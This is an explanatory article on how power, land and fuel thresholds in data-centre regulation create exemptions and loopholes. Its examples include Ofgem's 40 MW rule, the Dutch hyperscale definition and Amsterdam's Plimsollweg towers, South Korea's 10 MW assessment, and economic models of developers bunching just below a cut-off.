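# Size thresholds in data-centre regulation: how power and computing cut-offs create exemptions and loopholes

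## Why data-centre rules start at a certain size

A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses computers and the equipment that keeps them running. Banks, hospitals and governments use data centres to run their services, and technology companies use them to train and operate artificial intelligence (AI) models. As data centres have grown, governments have begun to regulate their electricity use, their effect on their surroundings and their security. Many of these rules apply only above a certain size, called a threshold or cut-off, so a project just below it can avoid duties that a nearly identical project just above it has to meet.

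### What the megawatts count

Servers, the computers that process and store data, use around 60% of the electricity in modern data centres, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Energy demand from AI*. Separate storage systems use about 5%, and networking equipment up to 5%. Cooling takes from 7% at an efficient "hyperscale" site (a very large one run by a cloud company) to over 30% at a less efficient site that a firm runs for its own needs. Batteries and backup generators cover power cuts and are rarely used.

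Regulators usually measure a data centre's size in megawatts (MW). A megawatt is a million watts, and it measures the rate at which a site can draw electricity at any moment, rather than the total it uses over a year. The grid has to meet that draw whenever it comes, so the megawatt figure largely determines which cables, substations and power stations a project needs.

Floor area is a poor guide to how much power a data centre uses. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found in *Global Data Center Survey 2026* that the most common rack, a cabinet of servers about as big as a large refrigerator, still draws only 4 to 5 kilowatts (kW), while a few per cent of facilities typically run racks above 50 kW. Two halls with the same floor plan can therefore differ tenfold in power. The gap is widening. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA expects that by 2027 a single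 advanced rack could have the peak demand of 65 households. A local zoning draft from the United States, *Definitions associated with Data Centers*, classes sites by maximum electrical demand "rather than building size".

A figure in megawatts can refer to different things. One is connection capacity, the most power a site may draw from the grid under its connection agreement. According to *Understanding connection capacity*, a guide from the Irish grid company ESB Networks, the customer states the highest demand it will need, the company writes that number into the agreement, and engineers design the connection to suit. An average home gets 12 kilovolt-amperes (kVA), and for a data centre one kVA is close to one kilowatt. Actual use may be well below the agreed capacity, since data centres fill up with servers gradually and, as the IEA notes, often oversize their grid connections at first.

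IT load is the power that computing equipment uses, excluding cooling and other overheads. It has more than one legal meaning. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) defines "installed information technology power demand" as the sum of the nominal demand of the machines in the computer rooms, and "rated information technology load" as the most that the building's power and cooling systems can support at the desired reliability. A hall built for 20 MW that so far holds 5 MW of servers has an installed demand of 5 MW and a rated load of 20 MW.

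Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, connects the IT load to the whole site. It is the facility's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so a perfect score would be 1. If a site draws everything it is allowed to draw, then

IT load = connection capacity ÷ PUE.

At a PUE of 1.25, a 100 MW connection supports 100 ÷ 1.25 = 80 MW of IT load, and the other 20 MW goes to cooling, electrical losses and other overhead. At 1.52, the average that Donnellan and colleagues report for 2026, the same connection supports only about 66 MW. New buildings routinely reach 1.3 or less. Larger ones also do better than average. The Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports an average of 1.36 when facilities are weighted by size. These are annual averages, but a connection has to cover demand on the hottest afternoon of the year, so the calculation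 gives only a first estimate.

Whether a data centre falls under a rule depends on which power the threshold measures, as well as the unit it uses. A site with 45 MW of IT load and a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.25 draws about 56 MW from the grid, so it would exceed a 50 MW threshold based on grid power but not one based on IT load.

### From a server room to a gigawatt campus

Ten ordinary racks in an office server room draw perhaps 50 kW, or 0.05 MW. According to the IEA, traditional data centres draw 10 to 25 MW, while hyperscale AI centres can exceed 100 MW and use as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households.

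Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW of IT power, more than the city of San Diego's average draw of about 800 MW. Epoch AI, a research group that works partly from satellite images of cooling equipment, estimates that about 80% of its figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Even allowing for that error, the campus is roughly 20,000 times the size of the server room, yet both are called data centres. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

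Mid-sized data centres are also getting larger. In the Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026), the share of surveyed facilities with at least 30 MW of IT capacity rose from 12% in 2023 to 24% in 2026. If this continues, a fixed threshold will cover more of the industry each year.

Size matters to grid operators because the largest data-centre campuses can need their own substations, their own high-voltage lines and the sort of contingency planning that utilities used to reserve for major power stations. A single campus can now exceed 1,000 MW, whereas traditional large industrial plants typically take 50 to 500 MW (Enriquez-Contreras, Alam and colleagues, *MegaWatt Mayhem*, 2025).

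### What crossing the line can trigger

The lightest consequence of crossing a size threshold is a duty to report. In the European Union, operators with at least 500 kW of installed IT demand must send energy and sustainability figures to a central database every year.

A threshold can also trigger an environmental or planning review. Since 17 September 2026, developers in Scotland have had to submit an environmental impact assessment with any planning application for a new data centre above 50 MW, according to Mondaq's *New Direction For Data Centres In Scotland*. Planning authorities still decide case by case whether smaller projects need one.

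Conditions on the grid connection cost much more. According to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026), Ireland's energy regulator decided in December 2025 to assess data centres above 10 megavolt-amperes (MVA, roughly 10 MW) partly on whether they can provide new generation on or near the site, and on whether new renewable generation will cover at least 80% of their annual demand. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, proposes in *Curate* (2026) that a data centre of 40 MW or more post a security of roughly £237,500 to £712,500 per MW when it accepts a connection offer. The data centre would get the security back once connected, but forfeit it if it pulled out.

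Some governments ban or pause large data-centre projects. The Netherlands bars new hyperscale sites from most of the country. In July 2026, New York suspended parts of its environmental permitting for facilities of 50 MW or more, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order* (2026).

A qualifying threshold is a minimum size that gives access to a benefit, such as faster approval or priority on the grid, so developers want to be above the line rather than below it. The UK's national planning route, where ministers make the decision instead of the local council, may offer such a benefit. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), the government's draft policy would give data centres on that route a "presumption of consent".

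### The case for having a cut-off

Paperwork costs about the same whatever the size of the project. Ofgem's main argument for leaving small sites out of its fee is that they would carry a similar administrative burden to large ones despite having much less effect on the energy system. If complying with a rule takes £200,000 of staff and consultants' time (an invented figure), that is £1,000 per MW for a 200 MW campus but £100,000 per MW for a 2 MW site, which may be enough to stop the smaller project. The regulator also has to pay people to read the filings and chase the missing ones.

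A related argument is that duties should be proportionate to how much a site can affect others. EU law applies this idea within a single regime. According to Travers Smith's *Too Big to Ignore*, reporting starts at 500 kW, while the more expensive duty to use waste heat starts above 1 MW of total rated energy input. A British cyber security bill similarly sets its thresholds by type of site. According to the government's policy paper *Data centres*, the bill covers ordinary data centres from 1 MW of rated IT load, but those that serve only their owner's IT needs from 10 MW.

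How much capacity a size cut-off exempts depends on how capacity is spread across projects. The best evidence on this comes from Britain's queue for grid connections, where Ofgem counted about 315 data-centre projects requesting a total of about 73,000 MW. Peak demand from all users in Great Britain is about 45,000 MW.

| Size of project | Number of projects | Capacity requested (MW) | Share of capacity |
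|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 MW | 11 | 76 | 0.1% |
| 10–50 MW | 47 | 1,370 | 1.9% |
| 50–100 MW | 51 | 3,492 | 4.8% |
| 100–500 MW | 166 | 36,632 | 50.2% |
| Over 500 MW | 40 | 31,408 | 43.0% |

The 206 projects above 100 MW hold 93% of the capacity. Ofgem set its threshold at 40 MW because projects above that size hold 99%, so a regulator can leave out the smaller projects and still cover almost all of the capacity.

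A 40 MW threshold would cover nearly all the power requested in the queue but miss most of today's sites. About three-quarters of the facilities in the Uptime Institute's survey have less than 30 MW of IT capacity, and Ofgem thinks that a material volume of the queue is speculative and will never get built. National totals also don't show local effects. A 35 MW project on a part of the network with no spare capacity may cause more trouble than a 60 MW project somewhere with plenty.

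A clear threshold also helps developers, because they can find out which rules will apply before they buy land. The UK's national planning route for data centres began without a size threshold, and lawyers at CMS said the regulations left "significant uncertainty" about which projects ministers would admit. Scotland's chief planner made a similar case for the 50 MW rule, arguing that developers who know about an assessment from the outset can plan for it and risk less delay later. However, developers can rely on a threshold only while it stays the same. The Scottish direction had no transitional provisions, so it also applied to applications that were already well advanced in the planning system.

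### Gradual harm and sudden duties

The effects of a data centre rise more or less gradually with its size, but its legal duties increase abruptly at a threshold. A 51 MW site does not use noticeably more power or water than a 49 MW site. Some effects do increase in steps, such as when a substation is full and the grid company has to build another, but the size at which this happens depends on the location, and there is no reason for that size to be 50 MW or any other round number.

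Under the Ofgem proposal, a 39 MW project would post no security, while a 41 MW project would post between about £9.7 million and £29.2 million, because the charge applies to every megawatt and not only to those above the 40 MW line. Economists call this kind of jump a notch. If the charge covered only the capacity beyond 40 MW, the larger project would post between £237,500 and £712,500, and its developer would have little reason to cut two megawatts. The notch still gives developers a reason to reconsider a 41 MW design, although its true cost is less than the full sum, since a developer who finishes the project gets the security back and pays only for tying up the money and for the risk of losing it.

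Ofgem acknowledges the risk of a "cliff-edge" and of gaming, and it expects that a fee at a given threshold may itself change how developers behave. It therefore proposes a power to move the threshold later. The consultation describes the fee as applying above 40 MW in some places and at 40 MW or above in others, so it is unclear whether a project of exactly 40 MW would have to pay.

### Exemption, avoidance and breach

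Projects end up outside a rule in different ways, and it is worth keeping them apart.

An exemption by design is one that lawmakers intended. Ireland's connection policy has an "Exempt Category" for data centres below 1 MVA (Matheson, 2026), so a 0.8 MVA site that uses it is doing what the regulator intended. Exemptions can also depend on criteria other than size. The British cyber security bill, for example, leaves out data centres of any size that the intelligence services provide.

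Avoidance means arranging a project so that it stays outside the rule without breaking it, and a loophole is whatever makes this possible. Florida's new statute shows how this might work. According to FSU College of Law's *The 50-Megawatt Threshold*, the law covers a single location with an expected monthly peak of 50 MW or more, and it does not combine a customer's loads at different locations. Two 45 MW sites in different towns would fall outside it, although together they draw 90 MW. A company might build them because it has customers in both towns, or because it wanted a single 90 MW campus and divided it to escape the statute. The law treats both cases alike, so whether this is an exemption or a loophole depends on what the legislature intended and why the company chose two sites.

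A breach occurs when a rule applies to an operator and the operator does not comply. Under Ofgem's proposal, every demand project (one that would draw power from the grid, not supply it) would have to provide a letter signed by a director stating whether it is a data centre. A false letter would be a misrepresentation, and the project would lose its connection agreement if this was discovered before the power went on. Breaches call for enforcement, and moving the threshold would not prevent them. The EU's reporting scheme has a problem with breaches. IIR's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres* puts the number of facilities that reported at around 770, about 36% of the estimated total of more than 2,000 that were eligible. On that estimate, the other 64% were large enough to report and did not.

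## What the threshold measures: power, land or fuel

Two data centres that do the same computing can differ widely in the land they cover, the power they draw from the grid and the diesel they keep on site. A government setting a size threshold must choose one or more of these measures, and its choice determines which projects the rule covers. The Netherlands, for example, bans the largest data centres from most of the country, but three towers in Amsterdam with a combined connection of 99 MW fall outside the ban, partly because they stand on too little land.

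### Power at the grid and power at the servers

Connection capacity is a proxy for the burden a site puts on the grid. The customer and the grid company agree on it, often years before the first servers arrive, and other authorities may know little about their contract. When two Dutch members of parliament asked about the power supply of the Amsterdam towers, the housing minister replied in April 2026 that the date of the grid contract was not public and that grid companies and their customers sign such contracts without any government decision (Kostić, Teunissen and Boekholt-O'Sullivan, 2026, *Vragen van de leden Kostić en Teunissen*).

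A developer can lower connection capacity without removing any servers. Suppose a rule starts at 70 MW and a developer plans 58 MW of IT load. At a PUE of 1.25 the site needs 72.5 MW and the rule applies, but improving the PUE to 1.2 cuts the need to 69.6 MW, just below the threshold. Few people would object to that, since the grid has less to carry. On-site generation is more doubtful. If the developer instead keeps the PUE at 1.25 and runs 20 MW of gas engines all the time, the connection can shrink from 72.5 MW to 52.5 MW, while the computing stays the same and the engines pollute the air nearby.

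IT load comes closer to measuring the computing itself. It counts only the power used by the computing equipment, so a better chiller or an on-site gas engine doesn't change whether a site meets the threshold. The operator declares the figure, which depends on when and how it is calculated. If the threshold applies to installed demand, a building can cross it years after opening, when the operator fills the last rooms or installs denser racks, without any construction that a planning authority would notice. If it applies to rated load, the design determines whether the site is covered, but an operator that keeps more equipment in reserve for reliability gets a lower figure from the same hardware. IT load is also an imperfect guide to computing because newer chips do more calculations per watt.

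### Land

Built area is a proxy for lost farmland, a changed landscape and competition with housing. It is hard to misstate, because it appears on the drawings submitted with a permit application and anyone can check it later from the air. But it is an even poorer guide to power than floor space, because a developer can add storeys without increasing it.

The word "area" is also ambiguous. It can mean the whole plot, the ground that the buildings cover, or the total floor space on all storeys. A ten-storey block that covers one hectare has ten hectares of floor space, so a 5-hectare threshold would apply to it if "area" means floor space but not if it means the ground covered.

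### Backup engines and stored fuel

Some rules apply to data centres based on the capacity of their emergency generators or the amount of fuel they store. Generator capacity indicates air pollution and noise, and roughly the size of the site, since the generators have to carry its load in a power cut. The amount of stored fuel indicates the risk of fire and spills. The developer usually declares both when applying for an environmental permit, after settling the design but before the site opens.

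Both quantities depend heavily on how cautious the operator is. A hypothetical site that draws at most 48 MW needs sixteen 3 MW diesel generators to carry its load. With two spares it has 18 generators and 54 MW of capacity, and with a complete second set it has 32 generators and 96 MW. A law that licensed power stations from 50 MW upwards, and added up the rated capacity of every generator, would exempt the site if it had no spares but cover it in the other two cases, although the site does the same computing in all three. If the law counted only the load that the generators could ever serve, the total would be 48 MW in each case and the site would always be exempt.

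Fuel varies even more. A large diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so running the whole site for 24 hours takes about 288,000 litres. An operator that wants 48 hours of cover needs twice as much. One with a reliable refuelling contract might keep eight hours' worth, or 96,000 litres. A fuel threshold between those figures would separate sites with the same power demand according to how many hours of backup they keep.

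The Dutch government relies partly on this indirect route. In August 2026 Willemijn Aerdts, the state secretary for the digital economy, declined to create a separate national duty to assess the environmental impact of data centres. One reason she gave was that data centres' emergency generators already fall under other mandatory environmental categories in practice (Aerdts, 2026, *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts*). She also said that existing law often requires an environmental assessment for permits, and that the cabinet does not add national requirements to European rules. The generator argument depends on data centres using diesel for backup, so a site that used batteries or a second grid line instead might escape those categories while drawing just as much power.

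### The Dutch rule: more than 10 hectares and at least 70 MW

The national ban followed a dispute over a large data centre that Meta planned in the province of Flevoland but never built. On 16 February 2022 the housing minister froze new hyperscale data centres in almost the whole country, then renewed the freeze twice while officials wrote a permanent rule, which took effect on 1 January 2024. The official gazette, the Staatsblad, published the rule with the government's explanatory notes as *Besluit van 20 december 2023, houdende wijziging van Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving* (2023).

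The rule defines a hyperscale data centre as one with both a built area of more than 10 hectares (about 14 football pitches) and a connection capacity of 70 MW or more. Buildings that function together as one data centre count together.

The government explained each number in the notes. At around 70 MW, a customer typically needs a direct connection to the high-voltage grid, which affects other users. The threshold applies to the capacity contracted for the finished site, so starting with a small connection does not help a developer who has contracted for a larger one later. The 10 hectares follow from the 70 MW, because a single-storey data centre of that power occupies roughly that area. They also match the size of existing hyperscale sites. For the low, wide buildings that officials had in mind, the two conditions therefore cover nearly the same projects.

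According to the notes, the government knew that its definition left out multi-storey data centres that combine a higher connection capacity with a smaller built area. It also gave reasons for leaving out smaller sites, saying that they fit more easily into the landscape and that smaller colocation centres, which rent space to several users, bring more economic benefit. These reasons concern land and economic value, and neither justifies exempting a site with a small footprint and a large demand on the grid.

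The notes imply that not every storey counts towards the threshold, since they allow a tall building to escape it by having a smaller built area. The legal text is less clear because it uses a Dutch phrase that translates literally as "built floor area". The 2022 draft, Rijksoverheid's *Besluit houdende wijziging van het Besluit algemene regels ruimtelijke ordening*, was clearer and referred to the ground-level area of the buildings.

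The rule bars municipalities from allowing hyperscale data centres in their land-use plans. They have until 1 January 2032 to amend those plans, and the government planned a further freeze to cover the period until then. Ministers can make an exception at a municipality's request in special or unforeseen situations. Data centres that already existed or had building permits keep their rights.

The ban does not cover the area around the port of Eemshaven, in the municipality of Het Hogeland in the far north-east, or the Agriport A7 business park in Hollands Kroon, north of Amsterdam. Both already had hyperscale data centres, and the government judged that they had more renewable power and less pressure on land than the rest of the country. The notes allow existing sites to expand in both places and new ones to be built in Het Hogeland. Provinces and municipalities still decide whether to permit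 each project.

Sites in these areas can be very large. Microsoft's data centre at Middenmeer, in Hollands Kroon, used 1.17 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, about 1% of all Dutch electricity, according to Dutchcowboys' *Eén Microsoft-datacenter verbruikt in zijn eentje 1 procent van alle stroom*. That is an average draw of about 134 MW. In June 2026 Microsoft bought another 37.5 hectares near Middenmeer. The land is still zoned for agriculture, and the municipality said nobody had applied to change that.

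### Three towers on Plimsollweg

The British company Pure Data Centres Group (Pure DC) is the developer of the Amsterdam project, on Plimsollweg in the city's western port area. In December 2025 Pure DC (2025) announced that a "hyperscale customer" had leased the whole campus of three 85-metre towers, each with 26 MW of data halls. It called the deal Europe's largest standalone hyperscale lease of the year. The Dutch newspaper NRC reported in January 2026 that the customer was Microsoft. The campus is a hyperscale data centre in the industry's sense of the term, but not in the legal sense.

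The project's size depends on the quantity measured. The connection figure and the built area come from the minister's written answers. The other figures come from Pure DC, including its project page, *Amsterdam Westpoort (AMS01)*.

| Measure | Three towers together | Line in the national rule |
|---|---|---|
| Connection capacity | 99 MW (33 MW per tower) | 70 MW or more |
| Capacity of the data halls | 78 MW (26 MW per tower) | none |
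| Built area | 2.2 hectares | more than 10 hectares |
| Plot | 5.68 acres, about 2.3 hectares | none |
| Building size | 94,660 m², about 9.5 hectares | none |

With Pure DC's target PUE of 1.2, 78 MW of computing equipment needs about 94 MW, which fits within the 99 MW connection. Press reports sometimes confused the computing load with the connection. Swissinfo's *Países Bajos admite no poder frenar un gran centro de datos* (2026) gave the electrical connection as 78 MW. Both figures are above 70 MW, so the mistake made no difference here, but it would have put the project on the wrong side of an 80 MW threshold.

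The project would not meet the land condition even if its buildings covered the whole plot, because they would still occupy less than a quarter of the 10 hectares. If the rule counted the area of all the floors, the project would fall short by only about 5%.

The dates matter as much as the measurements.

| Date | The project | The rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Planning begins | |
| 12 July 2019 | | Amsterdam freezes data-centre development for a year |
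| 3 December 2019 | Application to build three towers above the permitted height | |
| 6 November 2020 | City grants the building permit | |
| 16 February 2022 | | National freeze on hyperscale sites begins |
| 11 April 2022 | Application for three environmental permits, one per tower | |
| 1 January 2024 | | Permanent national rule takes effect |
| 15 July 2025 | Province grants the environmental permits | |

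The building application for the Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam was submitted during the city's own freeze. Dutch News' *Massive Amsterdam Microsoft data centre gets green light* (2026), summarising NRC, reported that the project escaped the local ban because its plans dated from 2016.

The three towers were exempt from the national ban for two reasons, each sufficient on its own. The first building permit dated from 2020, before the ban existed, and the ban exempts projects that already have a permit. The built area was also far below 10 hectares. The size exemption matters more for the design of the rule, because it would still apply if the developer started again. The minister, Boekholt-O'Sullivan, confirmed in reply to members of parliament that the ban would not cover the same three towers if someone applied for them today.

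Although the project fell outside the national ban, the province of North Holland still checked it against its own siting conditions for data centres. After talks with the province, the applicant dropped plans to use groundwater, and the data centre will be able to supply waste heat to a planned heat plant across the street.

### "And, not or" in parliament

Pieter Grinwis, a ChristenUnie member of parliament, raised the case during question time on 27 January 2026 (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen Grinwis*). He asked how a single American company could get three towers when homes and businesses were waiting for grid connections, and said the developer had cut the project into three with a "little trick". He also asked why anyone had needed tricks if the permit was older than the ban. He compared the case to tax avoidance, perhaps allowed by the letter of the law but contrary to its spirit.

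Mona Keijzer, then the caretaker housing minister, answered mainly with the dates. She then stressed that a hyperscale data centre must have both more than 10 hectares and 70 MW or more, "so not 'or' but 'and'". Grinwis proposed changing the "and" to "or". Keijzer said this could certainly be considered, but that it was up to the next cabinet.

Another member suggested that constructions like this one could be used to get around the ban. Keijzer doubted it. She said the towers together exceeded 70 MW, but she did not know whether the project would have gone over 10 hectares if built like data centres elsewhere in the country. According to the government's explanatory notes, 70 MW in a single storey takes about 10 hectares. At that ratio, 99 MW would take about 14 hectares, so a low-rise version would probably have met the legal definition, and the ban would have covered it if it had come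 later.

The towers were not designed to evade the national ban, because their design was in an application from December 2019, more than two years before the government announced the freeze. Amsterdam's scarce land is reason enough to build upwards.

Dividing the project into three permits did not change whether the ban applied. Techzine's *Microsoft leases new hyperscale data center in Amsterdam* followed NRC in describing the separate permits as the way the project got round the ban, and the three environmental applications did come after the national freeze. But in the April answers the minister rejected the suggestion that splitting had undermined the ban, because the three towers together had a built area of only 2.2 hectares. The notes to the decree would have required officials to add the buildings together anyway if they formed one data centre. The project fell outside the definition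 because building upwards kept its built area small.

Boekholt-O'Sullivan also called the "and" a deliberate choice by the legislature. The notes expressly exclude tall sites with more power on less land, so the exemption was intentional. But the government had justified the policy partly by the strain on the grid, and she acknowledged that the towers take up grid capacity that others cannot use. At full power, they would need about 0.87 TWh a year, or the output of 22 of the newest offshore wind turbines. The government wanted to protect smaller data centres because they serve many users, but Microsoft takes all of this site.

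### Four invented sites

The table applies the Dutch thresholds to made-up projects to show the difference between "and" and "or". Sites A and B do exactly the same computing.

| Site | Built area | Connection | "And" rule | "Or" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: compact, high power | 3 hectares | 100 MW | not covered | covered |
| B: sprawling, high power | 14 hectares | 100 MW | covered | covered |
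| C: compact, low power | 3 hectares | 20 MW | not covered | not covered |
| D: sprawling, low power | 12 hectares | 30 MW | not covered | covered |

The two rules give the same result for sites B and C but different results for A and D. Site A is the Amsterdam case. Site D might be an older, sparsely filled campus that takes up a lot of land but draws little power from the grid.

Under an "and" rule, a developer can avoid the rule by getting below either threshold, whichever is cheaper. The developer of site B could add a storey and cut the built area to 9 hectares, or leave the buildings alone and cut the connection from 100 MW to 69 MW. Under an "or" rule the developer would have to do both, and giving up nearly a third of the power would defeat the purpose of most projects.

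The "or" rule bans data centres with either a large footprint or a large connection, which suits a government that thinks each is harmful by itself. But it also catches site D, whose effect on the grid is modest, and it removes the incentive to build compactly, since a 100 MW project would be banned on 3 hectares as well as on 14. Stijn Grove of the Dutch Data Center Association argued in Techzine's *Seven new hyperscale data centers to be built in the Netherlands* that the big centres under attack use less energy and space than the many small ones the country would otherwise need.

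If the grid is the main worry, a rule based on connection capacity alone would be simpler. It would cover A and B and leave out C and D, regardless of how many storeys they have. The Netherlands would lose its direct limit on land use, but municipalities already control land use through their own plans.

The "and" rule also covers less of the power it was partly meant to control as equipment gets denser. The government's pairing of 70 MW with 10 hectares implies about 7 MW per hectare. The Amsterdam towers have 45 MW per hectare, mostly because of their height, but denser racks can raise the figure in a single-storey building too. At 20 MW per hectare, a single-storey data centre could reach 200 MW before it covered more than 10 hectares and the ban applied.

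An "or" rule would not have stopped the Plimsollweg project, which already had its building permit. It would matter for the next one.

### The definition under review

Soon after the January debate, Parliament adopted a motion by Grinwis, Flach and colleagues (2026) that described projects in Amsterdam and Lelystad as hyperscale data centres in practice, though not under the legal definition. It asked the government to tighten the legal criteria, to explore new conditions that would slow the growth of data centres or make them use the grid more flexibly, and to report back before the summer. On 30 March, *Motie van de leden Zalinyan en Grinwis* (Zalinyan and Grinwis, 2026) asked for a national approach to data centres as part of the country's main spatial plan.

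On 31 August Aerdts wrote that the hyperscale criteria were still 10 hectares and 70 MW, that the government was exploring ways to tighten them, and that an integrated national plan would follow in the autumn. She also wrote that AI gigafactories, the very large AI computing sites that the EU wants to support, always need a data centre but count as hyperscale only if their built area and connection capacity meet the definition. A compact gigafactory could therefore be legal in parts of the country where one covering more land is not.

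In early November the government said it was still working on a "broad approach" to data centres (Rijksoverheid, *Kabinet kiest voor AI die Nederland vooruithelpt*, 2026). Three days later a motion by Sandra Beckerman of the Socialist Party called for extending the ban to smaller data centres and to several built side by side (Beckerman, *Motie van het lid Beckerman over ook kleinere datacenters*, 2026). This would go further than replacing "and" with "or", because it would lower the threshold.

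The autumn deadline slipped as well. In a letter of 27 November, included in 1848.nl's *Verzoek tot omwisseling Commissiedebatten Digitale infrastructuur & economie en Digitale Grondrechten* (2026), the government promised the plan as soon as possible after the Christmas recess, perhaps only shortly before a committee debate on 21 January 2027. The 2023 definition applies until then.

A tighter definition may come too late for many projects. In March 2026 the Dutch Data Center Association counted at least seven hyperscale data centres that already had permits, four of them in Haarlemmermeer, near Schiphol airport. The association uses the industry's meaning of "hyperscale", so some of the seven may never have met the legal definition. Building has begun on Plimsollweg, where protesters broke into the construction site on 6 November, according to CNA's *Protesters break into Microsoft data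 centre site in Amsterdam* (2026).

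## Building just below the cut-off

The Amsterdam towers fell outside the Dutch ban because of their shape. If a rule depends only on megawatts, a developer can avoid it by building a smaller data centre. Whether this is worthwhile financially depends on the cost of complying and the income lost by building less capacity.

### When shrinking pays

Suppose each megawatt earns the developer b over the life of the site, before any cost of the rule, and a site that reaches a threshold of T megawatts has to meet a duty with a fixed cost F. A developer planning n megawatts, where n is above T, can build the whole plan and earn bn − F. Stopping just short of the threshold earns almost bT and avoids the duty. Shrinking is the better choice when

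bn − F < bT, which is the same as n < T + F/b.

F/b is the number of megawatts whose earnings would equal the cost of the duty. With a threshold of 50 MW, earnings of $2 million per MW and a duty costing $20 million, F/b is 10 MW, so developers shrink any plan between 50 and 60 MW to just under 50. A developer who had planned 59 MW gives up just over $18 million in earnings to avoid the $20 million duty, ending up less than $2 million better off. Customers lose the computing, and the government doesn't get the assessment or whatever else the duty was meant to provide.

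Some duties grow with the site. If a charge of c applies to every megawatt once the site reaches the threshold, the whole plan earns (b − c)n, and crossing pays only when

n > bT/(b − c).

If c is $0.4 million, the result is 100 ÷ 1.6 = 62.5 MW. The table compares the two duties. In each case, the alternative is to build just under 50 MW and earn about $100 million.

| Planned size | Earnings after a fixed $20 million duty | Earnings after $0.4 million on every MW | What the developer does |
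|---|---|---|---|
| 52 MW | $84 million | $83.2 million | shrinks under both |
| 61 MW | $102 million | $97.6 million | shrinks only under the charge |
| 65 MW | $110 million | $104 million | builds in full under both |
| 100 MW | $180 million | $160 million | builds in full under both |

If the threshold rose to 100 MW, developers would still shrink plans up to 10 MW above it to avoid the fixed duty, but they would shrink plans up to 25 MW above it to avoid the charge. That is double the previous range for the charge, which also applies to all the megawatts below the threshold.

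### What the model leaves out

Land, a substation and planning work cost about the same for 50 MW as for 60. The developer pays for them either way, so they don't affect the comparison above, but they can make the smaller site unprofitable. If they come to $110 million, any plan above 55 MW makes a profit without the rule. With the rule, a 60 MW plan loses $10 million whether the developer builds it in full or shrinks it to 50 MW, so the developer drops it, and only plans above 65 MW go ahead. The rule therefore stops every project between 55 and 65 MW without adding any below 50, and a researcher who looked only for a cluster just below the cut-off would wrongly conclude that it had no effect.

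The model also treats every megawatt as equally valuable. A cloud company that needs 60 MW in one place may have no use for 49 MW. A developer building without a signed tenant can choose the size more freely, so these developers would probably respond most to a threshold.

If the rule counts later additions, building 49 MW now and 20 MW later only postpones the duty, although the developer may still gain from the delay. If it ignores them, the developer can avoid the duty by starting small and expanding later, losing little more than time.

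### How to measure bunching

Bunching is an unusually large number of projects just on the favourable side of a threshold. Economists developed ways to measure it mainly for income tax, where people report earnings just below the point at which a higher rate starts. The same method works for megawatts. The researcher sorts projects into size bands, fits a smooth curve to the bands away from the threshold, and uses it to estimate how many projects the bands near the threshold would have held without the rule. The difference between that estimate and the actual count is the bunching.

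With invented numbers and a threshold at 50 MW:

| Size band | Projects the smooth curve predicts | Projects observed |
|---|---|---|
| 40–45 MW | 14 | 14 |
| 45–50 MW | 12 | 25 |
| 50–55 MW | 10 | 2 |
| 55–60 MW | 9 | 4 |
| 60–65 MW | 8 | 8 |

There are 13 more projects than expected just below the cut-off and 13 fewer just above it, as the model predicts if developers shrink their projects rather than abandon them. The shortage ends at about 60 MW, so the duty costs developers roughly as much as 10 MW of capacity is worth to them. The six projects still in that range probably belong to developers who couldn't shrink them, perhaps because a customer needed the full size.

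The method needs a lot of projects. When the curve predicts 12 projects, chance alone will often produce 9 or 15, and finding 5 when it predicts 2 means little.

Projects may also cluster just below a threshold for reasons unrelated to the rule. Manufacturers sell transformers and generators in standard sizes, and developers repeat the same data hall design, so five halls of 9.8 MW come to 49 MW regardless of the rule. A local substation may have limited spare capacity. Grid companies also connect larger customers at a higher voltage, which requires more expensive equipment. Comparing project sizes before and after a rule takes effect, or in places with and without it, helps separate these causes from the effect of the rule, because transformers, for example, come in the same sizes either way.

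### South Korea's 10 MW assessment

South Korea offers the most direct evidence on data centres. Its Distributed Energy Act took effect in June 2024. According to the law firm Yulchon's *Enactment Of The Operating Rules For Power System Impact Assessments* (2026), anyone planning to use at least 10 MW in a designated area must submit an assessment at the planning stage. It must cover the effect on the surrounding grid and any social and economic effects. The government applied the requirement nationwide but can exclude some areas.

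The government wanted to move large power users out of the capital region (Seoul, Incheon and Gyeonggi province), which had 72.9% of private data centres in 2023. It also wanted to stop "electricity reservation". Asia Business Daily's *Evaluation from Establishment to Employment and Finance... "Virtually a Ban Law"* explained that some developers applied for power without a concrete plan and then profited as the land rose in value.

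A pilot began in August 2024. Projects needed 70 points, and the draft criteria gave up to 60 for technical matters such as spare grid capacity. The rest depended on things like local tax revenue and jobs. A project got full marks for direct employment only if it employed more than 300 people, which few data centres could do because they run largely unattended.

The paperwork is a small part of the cost. Consultants were asking more than 100 million won (roughly $70,000) per 10 MW, but developers told 동아일보 that they might spend tens of billions of won on land, basic design and the assessment before learning that they could not get the power (*한국만 데이터센터 '전력영향평가' 규제… 유치 경쟁서 밀려*, 2024).

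The model can also include the risk of refusal. If a project has a probability p of approval and the developer gets nothing after a refusal, exceeding the threshold T is worthwhile only when the planned size n is greater than T/p. With a 10 MW threshold and a 50% chance of approval, developers would shrink every plan between 10 and 20 MW to just below 10 MW. The range is narrower if a refused developer can still build 9 MW on the same land.

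Bizhankook's *Why the Push to Move 'Power-Hungry' AI Data Centers to Rural Areas* reported that nobody had applied to the pilot by December 2024. *국가전력망 새 길 뚫어야 ‘AI 3강’ 혁신의 문 열린다* (장, 김 and 김, 2026) reports 318 data-centre applications by September 2025. The Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), which runs the grid, had found that it could not supply 149 of them, including 134 of the 210 in the capital region and all 18 in Incheon.

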